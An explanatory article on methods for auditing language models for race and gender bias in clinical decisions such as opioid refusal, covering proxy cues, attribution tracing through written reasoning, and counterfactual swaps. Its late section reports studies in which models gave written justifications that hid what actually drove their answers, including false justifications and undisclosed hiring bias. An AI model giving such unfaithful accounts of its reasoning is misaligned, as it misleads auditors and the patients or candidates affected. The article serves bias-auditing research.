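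Even then, an overlap isn't proof of bias. Asthma helped predict race in the notes Adam and colleagues studied, but a model that ignored a patient's asthma would be dangerous. For each word or group of words, someone has to decide whether it has a legitimate medical use in the question at hand.

A fixed list of descriptors avoids these judgements by leaving out proxy cues. Wang and colleagues' scores worked almost as well with a short list of pronouns, but every comment in that test mentioned a gender. In a medical note, a proxy cue can be a language, a country, the lack of a husband or a typing style, and what it suggests about the patient depends on the hospital. "Russian" suggested a white patient in Boston but need not do so elsewhere. Audits that use names, such as Young and Matthews' pain study, cover only one kind of proxy cue. Adding words to the list would help with countries and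 languages, but not with capital letters or extra spaces, which aren't words.

### When the model writes before it answers

Suppose that the model sometimes writes "the patient may be seeking drugs" before deciding about the opioid. These numbers are invented:

| | Black woman | White woman |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of writing the sentence | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Probability of refusal after the sentence | 0.90 | 0.90 |
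| Probability of refusal without it | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Overall probability of refusal | 0.34 | 0.235 |

The model refuses the Black woman 10.5 percentage points more often than the white woman. But once it has written the sentence in its reasoning, it is equally likely to refuse either woman. Swapping "Black" for "white" while keeping the reasoning fixed therefore doesn't change the chance of refusal, and the word's attribution score for the final answer would be zero.

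The influence of "Black" is on the earlier sentence, whose log-probability is ln(0.20 / 0.05) = 1.39 higher for the Black woman. To find this effect, an auditor has to score the reasoning as well as the answer, or let the model write new reasoning after the swap.

Researchers have found this problem in other tasks. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, report that existing tools tend to attribute outputs to the model's own intermediate reasoning instead of the original input. *Tokengeist* (2026) studied long conversations in which an answer depended on an earlier message. Ordinary scores pointed to one of the model's own replies instead of that message. On one dataset, average attention and AT2 found 18% of the original sources. The method found 87% when it traced each intermediate reply back through its own context.

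### Tracing scores back to the prompt

The simplest way to trace influence back through the reasoning is to multiply scores along each path, as attention rollout does between layers. Walker and Ewetz (2025) do this in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, and their approach works with any scoring method. For each generated sentence, they score the influence of everything before it, set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest to add up to one.

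Suppose the refusal gets 5% of its score from "Black", 15% from the medical findings and 80% from the sentence about seeking drugs. If that sentence gets 60% of its own score from "Black" and 40% from the findings, the traced share for "Black" is 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.53, compared with an ordinary score of 0.05. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) adds up longer paths in a similar way for models that process images and text.

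Walker and Ewetz tested the method on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with up to eight billion parameters. In maths problems with irrelevant sentences added, it spread the credit over the relevant sentences better than ordinary scoring in 17 of 20 comparisons. It also did better in every deletion test. The gains depended on how the underlying scores were calculated. For Llama 3 8B, the coverage measure rose from 0.26 to 0.44 with a method that removed sentences, but fell slightly, from 0.16 to 0.15, with integrated gradients.

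Setting negative scores to zero is a serious weakness in a bias audit. If the model gives the Black woman the opioid with a probability of 0.70 instead of 0.80, it will usually still write "yes". "Black" made that answer less likely, so its score is negative and the method discards it. Walker and Ewetz defend the choice by arguing that negative scores become unstable when they pass through many steps. The rescaling is also a problem because the shares always add up to one, so they can't show whether the descriptor had a larger effect in one prompt than in another.

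Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, keep the signs. They store the model's full response, then calculate its log-probability twice, first with the original prompt and then with selected words replaced by a token that marks the end of a text. The difference is the total to explain:

ΔF = log P(response | original prompt) − log P(response | masked prompt)

The method divides this total among the words by working backwards through the network, as gradient methods do, but it uses the average slope between the two runs instead of the slope at one point. Like integrated gradients, it therefore picks up a change even where the function has gone flat. The word scores add up exactly to ΔF, and a word that made the response less likely gets a negative score.

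On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace scored best of seven methods on one deletion measure in 10 of 13 tasks. It also found more of the facts that researchers had hidden in irrelevant text. When a question asked for two items, its top-scoring 10% of tokens contained 67% of the relevant text, compared with 46% for Pan and colleagues' method. When a question asked for eight, the figures fell to 14% and 8%. A proxy effect spread over many words would probably be at least as hard to find.

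An auditor with a counterfactual pair can use the same idea without dividing the change in log-probability among words, by scoring the Black woman's response under both prompts. If the prompts differ by only one word, that word accounts for the whole change. The result may still mislead, because reasoning often begins by restating the case. If the response includes "a 45-year-old Black woman", it will be much less probable under the white woman's prompt, whether or not race affected the refusal.

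Scoring each sentence separately helps with this. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) remove one sentence of the prompt or the reasoning at a time, recalculate the log-probability of every later sentence, and fit a linear model to the changes. The basic version takes about one run per sentence and requires access to log-probabilities but not to the model's weights. On four reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters, its scores were more faithful than those of an earlier method that also removed sentences. An auditor could use the newer method to separate the descriptor's effect on "may be seeking drugs" from its effect on the restatement of the case.

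All three methods explain a response the model has already written. They can't show what it would have written for another patient, so an auditor has to generate new responses to find out. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) found that the sentences that most influence later reasoning are typically those that make a plan or go back on an earlier step. In a medical case, the decisive sentence might be "Let me reconsider the risk of misuse", which doesn't mention race. To test its influence, an auditor could count how often such a sentence appears for each group, then insert it into the reasoning for both patients and compare the answers.

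The tests of these methods used maths, logic, science questions and searches for facts, not patient descriptors. In those tests, tracing influence through the reasoning recovered information that ordinary scores lose. We don't know whether it can recover an effect as small as a ten-point gap in prescribing.

### Can the written reasoning replace the heatmap?

Reading a model's reasoning would be much easier than tracing saliency scores through it. If the model writes that a patient may be seeking drugs because she is Black, an auditor can recognise the bias without a saliency method. Bias is harder to recognise when the reasoning doesn't mention race or gender.

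Researchers have known for several years that a model's account of its reasoning can leave out what changed its answer. Wei and colleagues cite studies, including 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues, in which models explained their answers without mentioning hints in their prompts, or wrote elaborate but false justifications for wrong answers that a hint had suggested. Those models are now old, and Wei and colleagues also cite 2025 evidence that written reasoning may be more faithful on harder tasks.

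Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, ran a more relevant test in which models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash assessed job candidates. Simple instructions against bias had seemed to work in earlier, more artificial tests but failed once the prompts included realistic details. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates, a bias that auditors could miss if they look only for discrimination against minorities. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Removing the internal directions that represented race and gender reduced it in every setting the study tested.

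The stated reasons could be accurate in most of those applications, since a gap of 12 points could come from as few as 12 decisions in 100. Even in those 12, the model may have given a genuine reason, such as limited experience, but applied a stricter standard to one group. No single explanation would show this, so an auditor would have to compare explanations for matched candidates and check whether the same experience counted as sufficient for one but not the other.

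In Ahsan and Wallace's clinical experiment with sparse autoencoders, none of the explanations gave race as a reason either. A mention of race in the reasoning is therefore worth investigating, but the lack of one is weak evidence that race had no effect.

An auditor can swap the descriptor or a proxy cue, rerun the model from the start and compare the final answers, regardless of what the reasoning mentions or leaves out.
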